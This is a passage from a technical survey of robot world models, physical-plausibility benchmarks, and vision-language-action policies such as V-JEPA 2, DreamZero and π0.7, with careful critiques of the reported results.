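*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes JEPA as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning, in which a model learns which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. But a relevant detail can be hard to predict. A hairline crack in a glass is both hard to predict and barely visible, yet it matters greatly when a robot is about to pick the glass up. MuZero's internal state kept whatever affected the score, but V-JEPA 2 learns from video without a score, so it has no signal for which details a later task will need. Predicting pixels also has a practical advantage, because a person can spot a mistake by watching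 a generated video but not by looking at a grid of numbers.

Assran and colleagues compared the two approaches on one of their robots. They adapted an earlier Cosmos model, from 2025, to the same robot recordings and planned with it in the same way.

| | Cosmos (2025), predicts video | V-JEPA 2, predicts features |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes per action | 800 | 8,000 |
| Planning time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
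| Reaching a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasping a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasping a box | 20% | 20% |
| Picking up and placing a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Picking up and placing a box | 0% | 50% |

Each predicted outcome took about 0.3 seconds with Cosmos and 0.002 seconds with V-JEPA 2. Picking up and placing an object took 18 actions, so a single attempt required more than an hour of planning with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2.

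The success rates are less convincing than the speed difference because Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates to choose from, and the two models differed in size and training data as well as in what they predicted. The people who adapted Cosmos had also invented its rival, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. Video models have since become much faster. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a model built on a later version of Cosmos that generates almost 11 frames a second on a single, more powerful chip.

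### Learning about actions from video that does not record them

A video of someone wiping a table shows the cloth moving but not the motor commands that moved it. A model trained only to continue such videos learns to predict what usually happens next, but planning requires predicting what would happen if the robot did something else.

DreamDojo's answer is to infer the missing actions. A first network looks at two consecutive frames, f_t and f_{t+1}, and compresses what it finds into a code â_t of only 32 numbers. A second network receives the earlier frame and the code, and has to redraw the later frame. Since 32 numbers cannot hold a whole picture, and the second network already has the earlier one, the code is most useful if it describes what changed. Training maximises

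E[log p(f_{t+1} | â_t, f_t)] − β · D_KL(q(â_t | f_t, f_{t+1}) ‖ p(â_t))

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second, weighted by β, penalises codes that differ greatly from a simple standard distribution, which discourages the network from storing more than it needs. Gao and colleagues call the code a latent action. They found that it mainly captured the wearer's actions in video from head-mounted cameras, where the wearer causes most of the change, and that similar movements by people and robots produced similar codes.

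The researchers trained a video model on about 44,000 hours of video of people doing everyday tasks, using these codes in place of recorded commands. They then replaced the part of the network that processes the codes with one that processes a particular robot's commands, and trained the whole network further on a smaller set of that robot's recordings. Video of people can help train a robot's model because objects respond to contact in the same way despite the differences between human and robot hands. A cup, for example, tips over the same way when either one pushes it.

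The code can't always separate a person's actions from other changes in the scene. If a cat jumps onto the table between two frames, the code has to capture that movement too. Training on a real robot's commands should partly correct this.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on a humanoid robot, with objects and movements that were not in its own training recordings. They compared the predicted frames with real ones, using a logarithmic measure of pixel error. Converted to squared error, their results imply that learning from human video with latent actions reduced the error by about 7% on one set of tests and 9% on another, compared with using no human video. Passive prediction of the same videos reduced it by 5% on the first set and not at all on the second. Using people's hand movements, recorded with special equipment, reduced it by 8% and 11%. The inferred actions were therefore almost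 as useful as recorded ones, though neither reduced the pixel error by much.

Pixel error may understate the benefit, because an object such as a cup takes up only a small part of the frame. Twelve volunteers watched pairs of videos set in unfamiliar surroundings, and in 73.5% of comparisons they judged the physics of the larger DreamDojo model better than that of the Cosmos model it started from. The comparisons don't measure how often either model got the physics right.

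DreamDojo also addresses a gap in most robot recordings, which mainly show experts succeeding. A model trained only on successes may predict that the gripper will lift a cup even when the command would send the gripper past the handle. This is a serious fault in a model used for planning because it makes bad actions look good. Gao and colleagues therefore included tests in which the robot reaches for an object and misses, or pats a toy without picking it up. Pretraining on human video improved predictions on these tests too.

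### Why predictions drift

Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so small errors add up. Suppose that one step of prediction adds an error of at most e, and that any error already present grows by at most a factor L. If d_h is the error after h steps, then

d_{h+1} ≤ L · d_h + e

Starting from a perfect observation, the error after H steps is at most e + eL + eL² + … + eL^{H−1}, which adds up to

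d_H ≤ e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

With e = 1 millimetre, the bound depends heavily on L.

| Growth factor L | After 5 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1 | 5 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 6.1 mm | 1.16 m |

When L is 1, the errors add up to H · e. L is below 1 in situations that correct themselves, such as a spoon sliding to the bottom of a bowl, and above 1 in unstable ones, such as a leaning stack of plates. The bound assumes that the first measurement is perfect and the laws are slightly off, whereas chaos makes a forecast fail because the first measurement is slightly off, even when the laws are known perfectly. A real robot has both problems, although its errors will often partly cancel instead of reaching the bound.

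If the robot looks again every five steps, it never relies on a prediction more than about 6 millimetres out, plus any camera error. This is why the Meta planner carries out one action and then plans again. A learned model can therefore replace exact rules for short stretches even if it is much less accurate. AlphaZero's rules were as reliable 50 moves ahead as one move ahead, which is far from true of any learned model of a kitchen.

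Some tasks require a robot to plan many steps before it starts, and observing its surroundings more often doesn't help with that. To put a cup away in a closed cupboard, the robot may first have to put the cup down and open the door. A planner that looks only a step or two ahead would reject this because it moves the cup further from its goal. Planning further ahead takes far more computation. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^5 plans of five steps and 10^50 plans of fifty. Assran and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the robot photographs of the cup in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, so people in effect did the long-range planning.

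Drift has another cause, which the formula includes in e. A model learns from real observations, but after the first step it has to work from its own predictions, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a network that predicts a planet's path. Its errors were small at first, but they soon led it to predict that the planet would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions in the training data made the network far more robust, because it learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. Too much noise, however, obscured the pattern.

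Robot models use similar remedies. V-JEPA 2's predictor is trained to predict two steps in a row from its own output. During training, DreamDojo's fast version generates up to 49 frames from its own earlier frames and learns from a slower, more accurate version. Gao and colleagues report that people can then steer the fast version for more than a minute without the picture degrading.

In one-minute tests, the typical pixel error was about 22% of the full brightness range for the fast model and about 20% for the slower one. The slower model's error was around 9% on a different set of tests, which lasted about five seconds. These results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the predicted video drifts from what the real robot did over a minute, even while it looks sharp and convincing.

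Planning can make these errors worse, because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result. If the model overestimates how well an unusual action will work, the search will tend to find that action. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, partly because larger movements were rare in the training data and the model's predictions for them were less reliable.

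### Testing generated video for physics

Two well-known benchmarks test whether a video model has learned physics and not just appearance. Physics-IQ, by Motamed and colleagues, uses films of real experiments. The model gets the beginning of each film and generates the rest, and software compares the result with the real footage. The researchers filmed each experiment twice, so they could also measure how much two real runs differ. IntPhys 2, from Meta, uses a method from research on infants. The model gets matched pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and the test checks whether the impossible one departs further from the model's predictions. When Meta released the test in 2025, most models did about as well as guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

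Comparing a model's video with a single real outcome can be unfair in robotics. If the real robot picked up a cup by the handle, a video that shows it gripping the rim can still be physically possible. Two benchmarks from late 2026 therefore test for violations of physical laws instead.

*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) collected 761 generated videos of robots doing tasks such as pouring, pushing and using tools. Two people checked each video for five kinds of violation and settled disagreements by discussion. The table gives the percentage of each model's videos in which they found a violation.

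| Model | Object moves without contact | Object appears, vanishes or duplicates | Object passes through a solid | Robot's rigid parts bend or stretch | Rigid object changes shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 19.7 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 73.8 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 75.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 91.7 | 29.4 | 38.3 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 | 39.8 |
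| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 57.6 | 66.0 |

The averages understate how often the videos go wrong, because each one is taken across several kinds of violation. In almost three quarters of the best model's videos, the robot bent or stretched. That figure excludes videos in which a different robot arm or a human hand appeared and did the task, of which there were 95 across all the models. The three models built for robotics did better on average than the two general video generators, HunyuanVideo and Wan.

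Yang and colleagues also built software that looks for the same violations by tracking objects and reconstructing the scene in three dimensions. It agreed with the human labels better than Gemini 4 Argon did when given 16 frames from each video. But it also reported violations in 130 recordings of real robots, flagging each kind in 12% of them on average, compared with 31% of Cosmos 3 Nano's videos. The researchers assumed the real recordings had no violations and didn't have people check them, so nobody knows how often the human judges would have wrongly flagged them.

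*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 300 robot tasks. For each task, a model generated a video from a picture and an instruction. The video could earn one point for each of six physical criteria and one for following the instruction. The researchers trained an AI judge on more than 12,000 human ratings to award the points.

| Model | Total (out of 7) | Contact | Support and motion | Following the instruction |
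|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 6.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| MiniMax H3 | 6.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 6.55 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 5.47 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Cosmos 3 | 4.93 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

All 13 models scored lowest on contact, where errors include objects moving before the gripper touches them, and on support and motion, where errors include objects hovering or falling at the wrong speed. Most also did worse with simple grippers than with robot hands, and the six best models did worst on views from a camera on the robot's wrist.

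On 1,400 human ratings that it had not seen in training, the judge agreed with people 74% of the time, but only 70% on contact and 66% on support and motion, where guessing would give about 50%. Chu and colleagues' main finding therefore rests on the judge's least reliable judgments. For every model, the scores on these two criteria also differ by less than 0.01, which suggests that the judge barely distinguishes between them. The ranking also includes no real footage, so it doesn't show what score a video of a real robot would get.

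Cosmos 3 beats HunyuanVideo in RoboProbe but loses to it in WorldPhy. The benchmarks used different tasks, and WorldPhy deducts a point when one robot arm changes into another, an error RoboProbe has no category for. But their results also differ on contact, which both cover. RoboProbe's human labellers found contact violations in 20% of its Cosmos 3 videos, while WorldPhy's judge found them in 42% of WorldPhy's. The human labels deserve more weight, but a ranking that depends so much on the test is of little use to someone choosing a model for a robot.

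On both benchmarks, however, contact remains a common point of failure for world models. This weakness matters for robotics because robots are most useful when they touch things.

### Orbits without gravity

A model could pass every visual test and still have learned only what usually happens. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the difference in planetary motion, where the right answer is known. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits because he had found that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them with a law of force, which also applies to falling apples:

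F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict their next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

They then gave the network a new task. They showed it some of the true forces on the planets and trained it to predict the rest. If it had worked out Newton's law in order to predict orbits, this should have been easy, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law that best described the network's answers, and found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One was

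F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search found Newton's law every time.

That comparison slightly favored the other model. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not easily have inferred that mass from the path. This may explain some of the errors, but it doesn't explain why the network got the effect of distance wrong.

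Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks represented little beyond what was necessary to predict the next move. Similarly, a model might learn enough to draw the next frame of a jug standing on a table without representing how full the jug is, which matters only once somebody lifts it.

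Liu and colleagues replied that ordinary transformers can learn Newton's law with the right setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop the predictions from drifting. The network then learned Kepler's solution. Its internal activity encoded the size and shape of each ellipse almost perfectly, but encoded the force less well.

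Newton's solution appeared when they let the network see only the last two positions instead of a hundred. The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt,

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + (F/m) · Δt²

Two positions give every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, F/m, so the network has to compute that. A linear formula could now predict the force from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999, up from about 0.9.

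This is good evidence that transformers can represent a physical law, but weaker evidence that they will discover one. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs two, and they simulated a single planet under a gravity of fixed strength. Their measurement also differs from that of Vafa and colleagues, who tested networks on new tasks. Being able to read the force from a network's activity does not show that the network would use it on such a task.

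The network with a hundred positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the one that had found the force, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A robot that needs to predict only familiar movements may therefore do better without the underlying law. People, for example, catch balls without knowing Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the law becomes necessary in situations far outside the training data. If so, these results matter more for machines meant to do science than for robots that clear tables.

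### Whether plausible video predicts success in control

Nobody has shown that world models that generate more plausible-looking videos make robots more successful. RoboProbe and WorldPhy score videos, and Chu and colleagues leave using their judge to improve robot control to future work. World-in-World, a 2025 benchmark in which agents planned with different world models, found that visual quality alone did not guarantee success and that how well the predictions followed the agent's actions mattered more.

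A predicted video can obey physical laws and still be useless for planning if it doesn't show what the robot's command would do. For example, it might show a gripper closing on a cup and lifting it when the proposed command would have missed the cup. A model can also be useful despite inaccurate predictions. When Assran and colleagues plotted V-JEPA 2's predictions for one reaching task, the movement with the best score went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. The arm still reached its target because the robot could observe the scene again and take another step.

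Some violations would still ruin a plan. If a predicted cup rises before the gripper touches it, the planner may produce a plan that never grips the cup. A bend in the robot's predicted forearm may do no harm if the fingers end up in the right place. An average over all violations treats these two errors alike, so it may predict success poorly even if some kinds of violation predict it well.

Testing robots directly is also difficult. Some benchmarks extract commands from a generated video and run them in a simulator, but Yang and colleagues point out that a failure may then come from the extraction software rather than the video. A fairer experiment would keep the robot, the planner and the tasks the same and change only the world model. It would also need enough trials to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 80%, because a difference of that size could easily be luck with ten trials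 per task.

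## Robot policies and how far they generalize

Meta's planner compared thousands of predicted outcomes before each movement. The best-known robot models of 2026 mostly skip that search. They are policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Companies increasingly train a single policy on recordings from many different robots. No set of recordings covers every situation a robot will encounter in a kitchen, so the value of such a policy depends on how well it handles situations missing from its training recordings.

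### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a vision-language model, a network already trained on huge numbers of images and texts. It therefore starts with some ability to recognize a mug and interpret an instruction like "put it in the sink." Engineers then train it on recordings of robots. In most of these, a person directly controls the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation.

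*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a VLA from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up. The VLA's pretrained part, the backbone, is Google's open Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters. The backbone encodes images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and the text of the instruction. It also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the backbone's internal activity to produce a chunk of 50 motor commands, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a chunk based on newer images.

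Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

E[log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t)]

Here o_{t−T:t} is the recent observations, C_t is the prompt, and a_{t:t+H} is what the robot in the recording did next. The policy learns to assign high probability to the recorded movements. The objective doesn't measure whether the table ends up clear.

Imitation is hard because people do the same job in different ways. If a glass is behind a cereal box, half of the operators may reach around the left side and half around the right. A network that learned the average of their movements would push the gripper into the box. *π0* (2024) describes Physical Intelligence's first VLA, which avoids this with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

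During training, the computer takes a recorded chunk a, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two in a random proportion τ between 0 and 1:

a^τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture travels in a straight line from noise to the recorded movement, as *SeqVLA* (2025) explains. Its velocity along that line is always a − ε. The action expert v_θ receives the mixture, the observations and the prompt, and has to predict the velocity. Training reduces

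L(θ) = E‖v_θ(a^τ, o, C, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

When the robot is operating, the action expert starts from fresh noise, with no recorded movement to aim for. In π0.7, it then follows its own predicted velocity for five short steps.

Suppose a single number describes the movement, with +1 for reaching left of the box and −1 for reaching right, and both are equally common in the recordings. Starting from a noise value of 0.5, a perfectly trained network would move the number to 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and then 1.00. The number first moves toward the middle because pure noise gives no information about which side to choose. As τ rises, a positive mixture is more and more likely to have come from a recording of a reach to the left, so the predicted velocity turns toward +1. A start at −0.5 likewise ends at −1, and very few starts end in between.

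One network can control many robots because the robots differ only in the network's inputs and outputs. Each robot sends the network images and joint positions and receives a list of numbers. A label in the prompt specifies whether those numbers are joint angles or gripper positions, and ordinary control software moves the robot accordingly.

Developers usually train VLAs only on good demonstrations, because a policy trained on clumsy ones learns to be clumsy. Ai and colleagues also trained on slow attempts and failures. They labelled each recording with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked the stretches where the robot made a mistake. When they run the robot, they ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than that of about 85% of the recordings of that task.

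They can also give π0.7 an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate 14-billion-parameter model generates this image from the current camera view and the next instruction, so a person doesn't have to photograph the goal beforehand, as was necessary with Meta's robot.

### What a world action model changes

A vision-language model learns mainly from still images, which show what a shoelace is but not how a knot comes undone. A world action model (WAM) starts instead from a model that generates video. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present DreamZero, a WAM that Nvidia built on an open video generator with 14 billion parameters. ("Zero-shot" means without training examples of the particular task, object, place or robot.)

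Let h be the images so far, c the instruction, q the joint positions and o⁺ the images to come. DreamZero predicts the coming images and the actions a together, and their joint probability splits into two parts:

p(o⁺, a | h, c, q) = p(o⁺ | h, c, q) · p(a | h, o⁺, q)

The first part is video prediction. The second is inverse dynamics, which means working out which movements would turn the present scene into the predicted one. DreamZero does both in one network, with the same flow-matching loss as before applied to video and actions together. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) distinguishes DreamZero from a VLA by its outputs. A VLA returns a sequence of actions, while DreamZero returns both a sequence of images and a sequence of actions.

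DreamZero generates one predicted future and the movements that go with it, whereas Meta's system plans by comparing alternatives. After each chunk of movements, DreamZero replaces the predicted images in its memory with real camera images, which limits how far its predictions drift from reality.

Generating video is slow. A simple version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to generate each 1.6-second chunk of movement. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds on Nvidia's newest chips, partly by training the network to choose good actions while the accompanying video is still mostly noise.

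In reported tests, most of DreamZero's failures began in the video it predicted. When the video showed a bad movement, the robot carried it out. A larger video model gave both better predictions and better control. This is some evidence that better video prediction improves robot control, but a larger model can differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of video quality.

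The two designs already overlap. π0.7 is a VLA, but its goal images come from a model that predicts what the scene will look like.

### New positions, objects and buildings

"Generalization" covers several abilities. A robot that has learned to clear one breakfast table may need to handle a cup in a different position, an unfamiliar kind of mug, or another family's kitchen. The same policy may also have to control a robot with longer arms or perform a new task, such as scraping candle wax off the tablecloth.

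Even changes of position can make a policy fail. Ye and colleagues trained VLAs on 12 to 40 hours of recordings for each of three jobs, including packing fruit and clearing a table. VLAs with no earlier robot training did not learn to grasp the objects accurately when the table's height and distance and the objects' placement changed. VLAs already trained on thousands of hours from other robots did much better.

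Ye and colleagues ran their tests in a different region from where they had collected their recordings, so every test involved new surroundings and objects. They call a task "seen" if the training data include the same motion with the same type of object. For example, folding a black shirt after training on red ones is a seen task, but folding socks is not. The table compares DreamZero with the better of two VLAs that had prior robot training, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. "Progress" gives credit for partly finished tasks.

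| Test | DreamZero | Better VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot robot, seen tasks, progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot robot, unseen tasks, progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, unseen tasks, progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka arm, unseen tasks, full success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Nvidia ran these tests on its own model, DreamZero, though one of the VLAs that DreamZero beat was also Nvidia's. It trained all the models on the same recordings for the same number of steps, but each step uses more computing power in a larger model, and DreamZero is several times larger than a typical VLA. Predicting video may therefore not be the only reason DreamZero did better.

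The last row is also weak evidence by itself, because each model had only 40 attempts at unseen tasks on the Franka arm. DreamZero succeeded nine times and GR00T five. Partial credit can also make a policy look better than it is. Ye and colleagues noticed that the VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, so they received some credit even when they weren't responding to what they had been told to do.

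The main evidence on how well robot policies work in new buildings comes from Physical Intelligence. *π0.5* (2025) describes experiments held only in places absent from the training data. The researchers made their measured comparisons in mock homes, then took the robot to three real ones. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, where the robot had to tidy objects, open furniture and wipe up spills. It followed considerably more of its instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did.

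Each job had three to six instructions, which were counted separately. A household would notice how often the robot finished a whole job more than how often it followed a single instruction. If a robot followed 90% of its instructions and its errors were independent, it would finish a six-step job without a mistake only about 53% of the time.

### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Most of Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding recordings came from a small, light two-armed robot. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, have less precise grippers, and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time.

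For comparison, the researchers asked ten of the company's best teleoperators to do the same job. They averaged 375 hours of experience and knew how to fold shirts with the small robot, but had never tried it with the UR5e arms. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. On the researchers' measure of partial progress, the teleoperators scored slightly higher than the policy, at 90.9% against 85.6%.

The training data for π0.7 included the UR5e arms doing other jobs, such as putting a bag into a backpack, but not handling laundry. News reports and summaries sometimes say incorrectly that the model had never controlled this robot. The task still tested generalization, because π0.7 could not simply replay the movements it knew. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it, but with the UR5e, π0.7 approached the cloth from straight above, which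 suits the larger arms better.

The comparison with people also needs care, because it matches the policy with experts on their first attempts through an awkward remote control. The operators would probably have improved with practice, and most adults can fold a shirt with their own hands almost every time. The robot fails with one shirt in five, so it has not mastered laundry by the standard of ordinary housework.

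After training on the AgiBot robot, DreamZero adapted to another two-armed robot, YAM, which it had never encountered, with 30 minutes of recordings of YAM handling objects. It could still follow instructions for tasks outside those recordings. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues showed DreamZero videos, without motor commands, of tasks it had not learned. Either 12 minutes of video of people or 20 minutes of video of YAM doing the tasks raised DreamZero's progress on them with the AgiBot robot by more than 42% in relative terms.

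### One model for many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues argued that specialised systems should beat general ones. Results from π0.7 partly test this claim. Physical Intelligence had earlier used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models to fold laundry, make espresso and build cardboard boxes. The single π0.7 model matched their success rates without extra training for each task, and it folded laundry and built boxes faster.

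This is evidence that one network can learn many skills with little loss of performance on each. It is weaker evidence that a generalist can be trained without specialists, because π0.7 was trained partly on recordings of those specialists. Performance fell when Ai and colleagues removed all recordings of robots acting autonomously during evaluations from the training data.

New tasks are harder, but without any recordings collected for them, π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, spin a desk fan and wipe a pair of headphones. In the training data, robots cleared tables by putting dishes in a dish bin and rubbish in the trash. When the researchers told π0.7 to do the reverse, it often did, while earlier models tended to ignore the instruction and repeat the pattern from training.

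According to Ai and colleagues, success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. They cannot be certain which tasks are unseen, because the training data is so large that a related skill may appear in it under another name or in the background of another task.

### The air fryer

The best-known example of a new task shows how hard that question is. Ai and colleagues wanted a mobile robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a small oven with a basket that slides out like a drawer. They had collected no demonstrations of the task.

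Physical Intelligence first gave π0.7 a single instruction to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to the company's web article *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the job with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

After several coached attempts, the researchers used the coach's instructions to train a second model to choose the next instruction based on the scene. With this model in place of the human coach, the robot did about as well as it had with live coaching. Nobody had to guide its arms by remote control at any stage.

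The researchers also searched the training data for the source of the skill. They found two recordings from a home in which a robot handled an air fryer's basket, in one case pushing it in, and material in DROID, a public collection of recordings made with Franka robot arms. Physical Intelligence writes that these recordings look quite different from what its mobile robot did. It thinks the result suggests that π0.7 combines pieces of behaviour in new ways, much as a language model combines pieces of text.

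*Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, examines the DROID footage that the company had published. The footage shows a Franka arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. This is nearly the whole task, with a bottle instead of a sweet potato. The article compares the case to data contamination in language models, where a model seems to solve a test problem but its training data included something very similar.

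Ai and colleagues anticipated the objection and accept that π0.7 may mostly be "remixing" skills from other situations. But they argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Either way, the robot can do a new task without the user having to collect demonstrations of it.

The two sides agree about what happened but disagree about how far π0.7 can generalize. If it needs a close precedent, its abilities end roughly where its recordings do, and it will fail on an appliance that opens in an unusual way. If it can piece a task together from less similar recordings, it should manage many appliances that nobody has recorded. The bottle makes the first reading more plausible than the company's description suggests. But even with a close precedent, the policy had to transfer it from a single fixed arm to a mobile robot with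 a different shape and connect it to spoken instructions.

Researchers could help decide between them by removing every air-fryer recording, training the model again and repeating the test. In a broader experiment, Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks. Performance on several short unseen tasks fell far more than when they removed a random 20%. This shows that variety helps, but not why, because the most varied recordings are also the most likely to contain a close match to a test task.

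During coaching, the person decided that the drawer had to open before the potato went in, and the robot supplied the movements. The later autonomous version learned the order of the steps from that person. The robot took on a new job without new demonstrations, which could be very useful in a home, but it did not work out for itself how to use an air fryer.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind released two generations of its robot model within four months. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the first in July and emphasised whole-body control, fine finger movements and teamwork between robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the second in November and described it as the company's most capable VLA.

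The system has two parts. One model processes the instruction and the camera video and plans what to do, and another produces the movements. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, reports that Google tested the system on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs and using a pipette. In the company's laboratory tests, the system's success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. The improvement in success rate is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 10% to 20% and one from 45% to 90% are both increases of 100%.

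Apollo 2 humanoid robots running the system assembled car components at several Mercedes-Benz plants in Europe with a 96% success rate. If a robot attempted one assembly a minute, it would still fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that eliminating the remaining 4% of failures would be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks.

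Parada's remark matters here because mastery requires both. AlphaZero required no such choice in chess, because each network had only one game to learn. A factory can also arrange its parts and tools so that the same situation recurs all day, so 96% there is weak evidence of how well a robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

A robot that understands unusual requests can also understand dangerous ones. DeepMind released 1,500 prompts designed to make a robot do something harmful. It reported a safety rate of 98.8% for a system using its Gemini 4 Argon model, compared with 73.5% for its earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2.

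### Shared tests

A company that tests its own robots chooses the tasks, sets up the rooms, decides what counts as success and can keep working until the results look good. Even when companies are honest, this makes one company's 80% hard to compare with another's 96%. Shared tests put different policies through the same trials.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spread the testing across seven academic institutions that owned the same type of robot. A network of evaluators compared policies in pairs in many settings, without a fixed list of tasks and rooms. The first round covered seven policies in more than 600 paired trials. The paper reports that this method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing in one place. But a ranking does not show how good the best policy is, since the winner of a comparison may only have failed less badly.

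In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured success rates directly, using a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks and 18 real-world tasks, all for two-armed robots. They supplied about 100 demonstrations for each training task, trained 30 policies on them, and usually ran each policy 150 times per simulated task. They tested ten policies on real robots, with ten trials per task, or 180 per policy. Three people scored each real-world trial without knowing which policy controlled the robot.

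For comparison, experts controlled the same robots by teleoperation. The table shows the best success rates as of 3 July 2026, when the researchers froze their results.

| Test | Best policy | Success | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes and objects | Spatial Forcing | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | X-VLA | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 12.1% | 74.3% |
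| New instructions | π0.5 | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Average of the simulated tests | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% | 76.0% |
| Real robots | π0.5 | 12.8% | 100% |

The operators had a perfect record on the real robots using the same robot arms and grippers as the policies, so the hardware was good enough and the difference lay in the control. However, they were not typical users, since they had more than 1,500 hours of practice each and had helped record the demonstrations.

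The test of changed scenes gives the clearest evidence on modest generalization. In half of the trials, the simulated room looked much as it had in training. In the other half, Chen and colleagues made changes that would hardly trouble a person: they varied the background, lighting and objects and added up to 25 pieces of clutter. Scores were out of 100, with credit for partial progress. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score fell from 22.0 to 1.6, and that of Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training in judging three-dimensional positions, fell from 21.3 to 7.0.

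New instructions were harder still, and every policy succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials. The training data included the required skills, such as grasping, but not the particular goals. Following the instructions therefore required the same sort of recombination that Physical Intelligence reports for π0.7.

The highest-ranked world action model, X-WAM, had a 3.8% success rate in simulation, behind several VLAs. This shows that predicting video does not guarantee better control, but it does not contradict Nvidia's result, because DreamZero was not tested.

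On the real robots, π0.5 succeeded in 23 of 180 trials. Eleven of those successes came from two of the simpler tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. It never succeeded at plugging in a charger or hanging up mugs. Its success rate was 21.7% on one type of robot and 3.3% on another, but each type also had its own tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to the robot's body alone.

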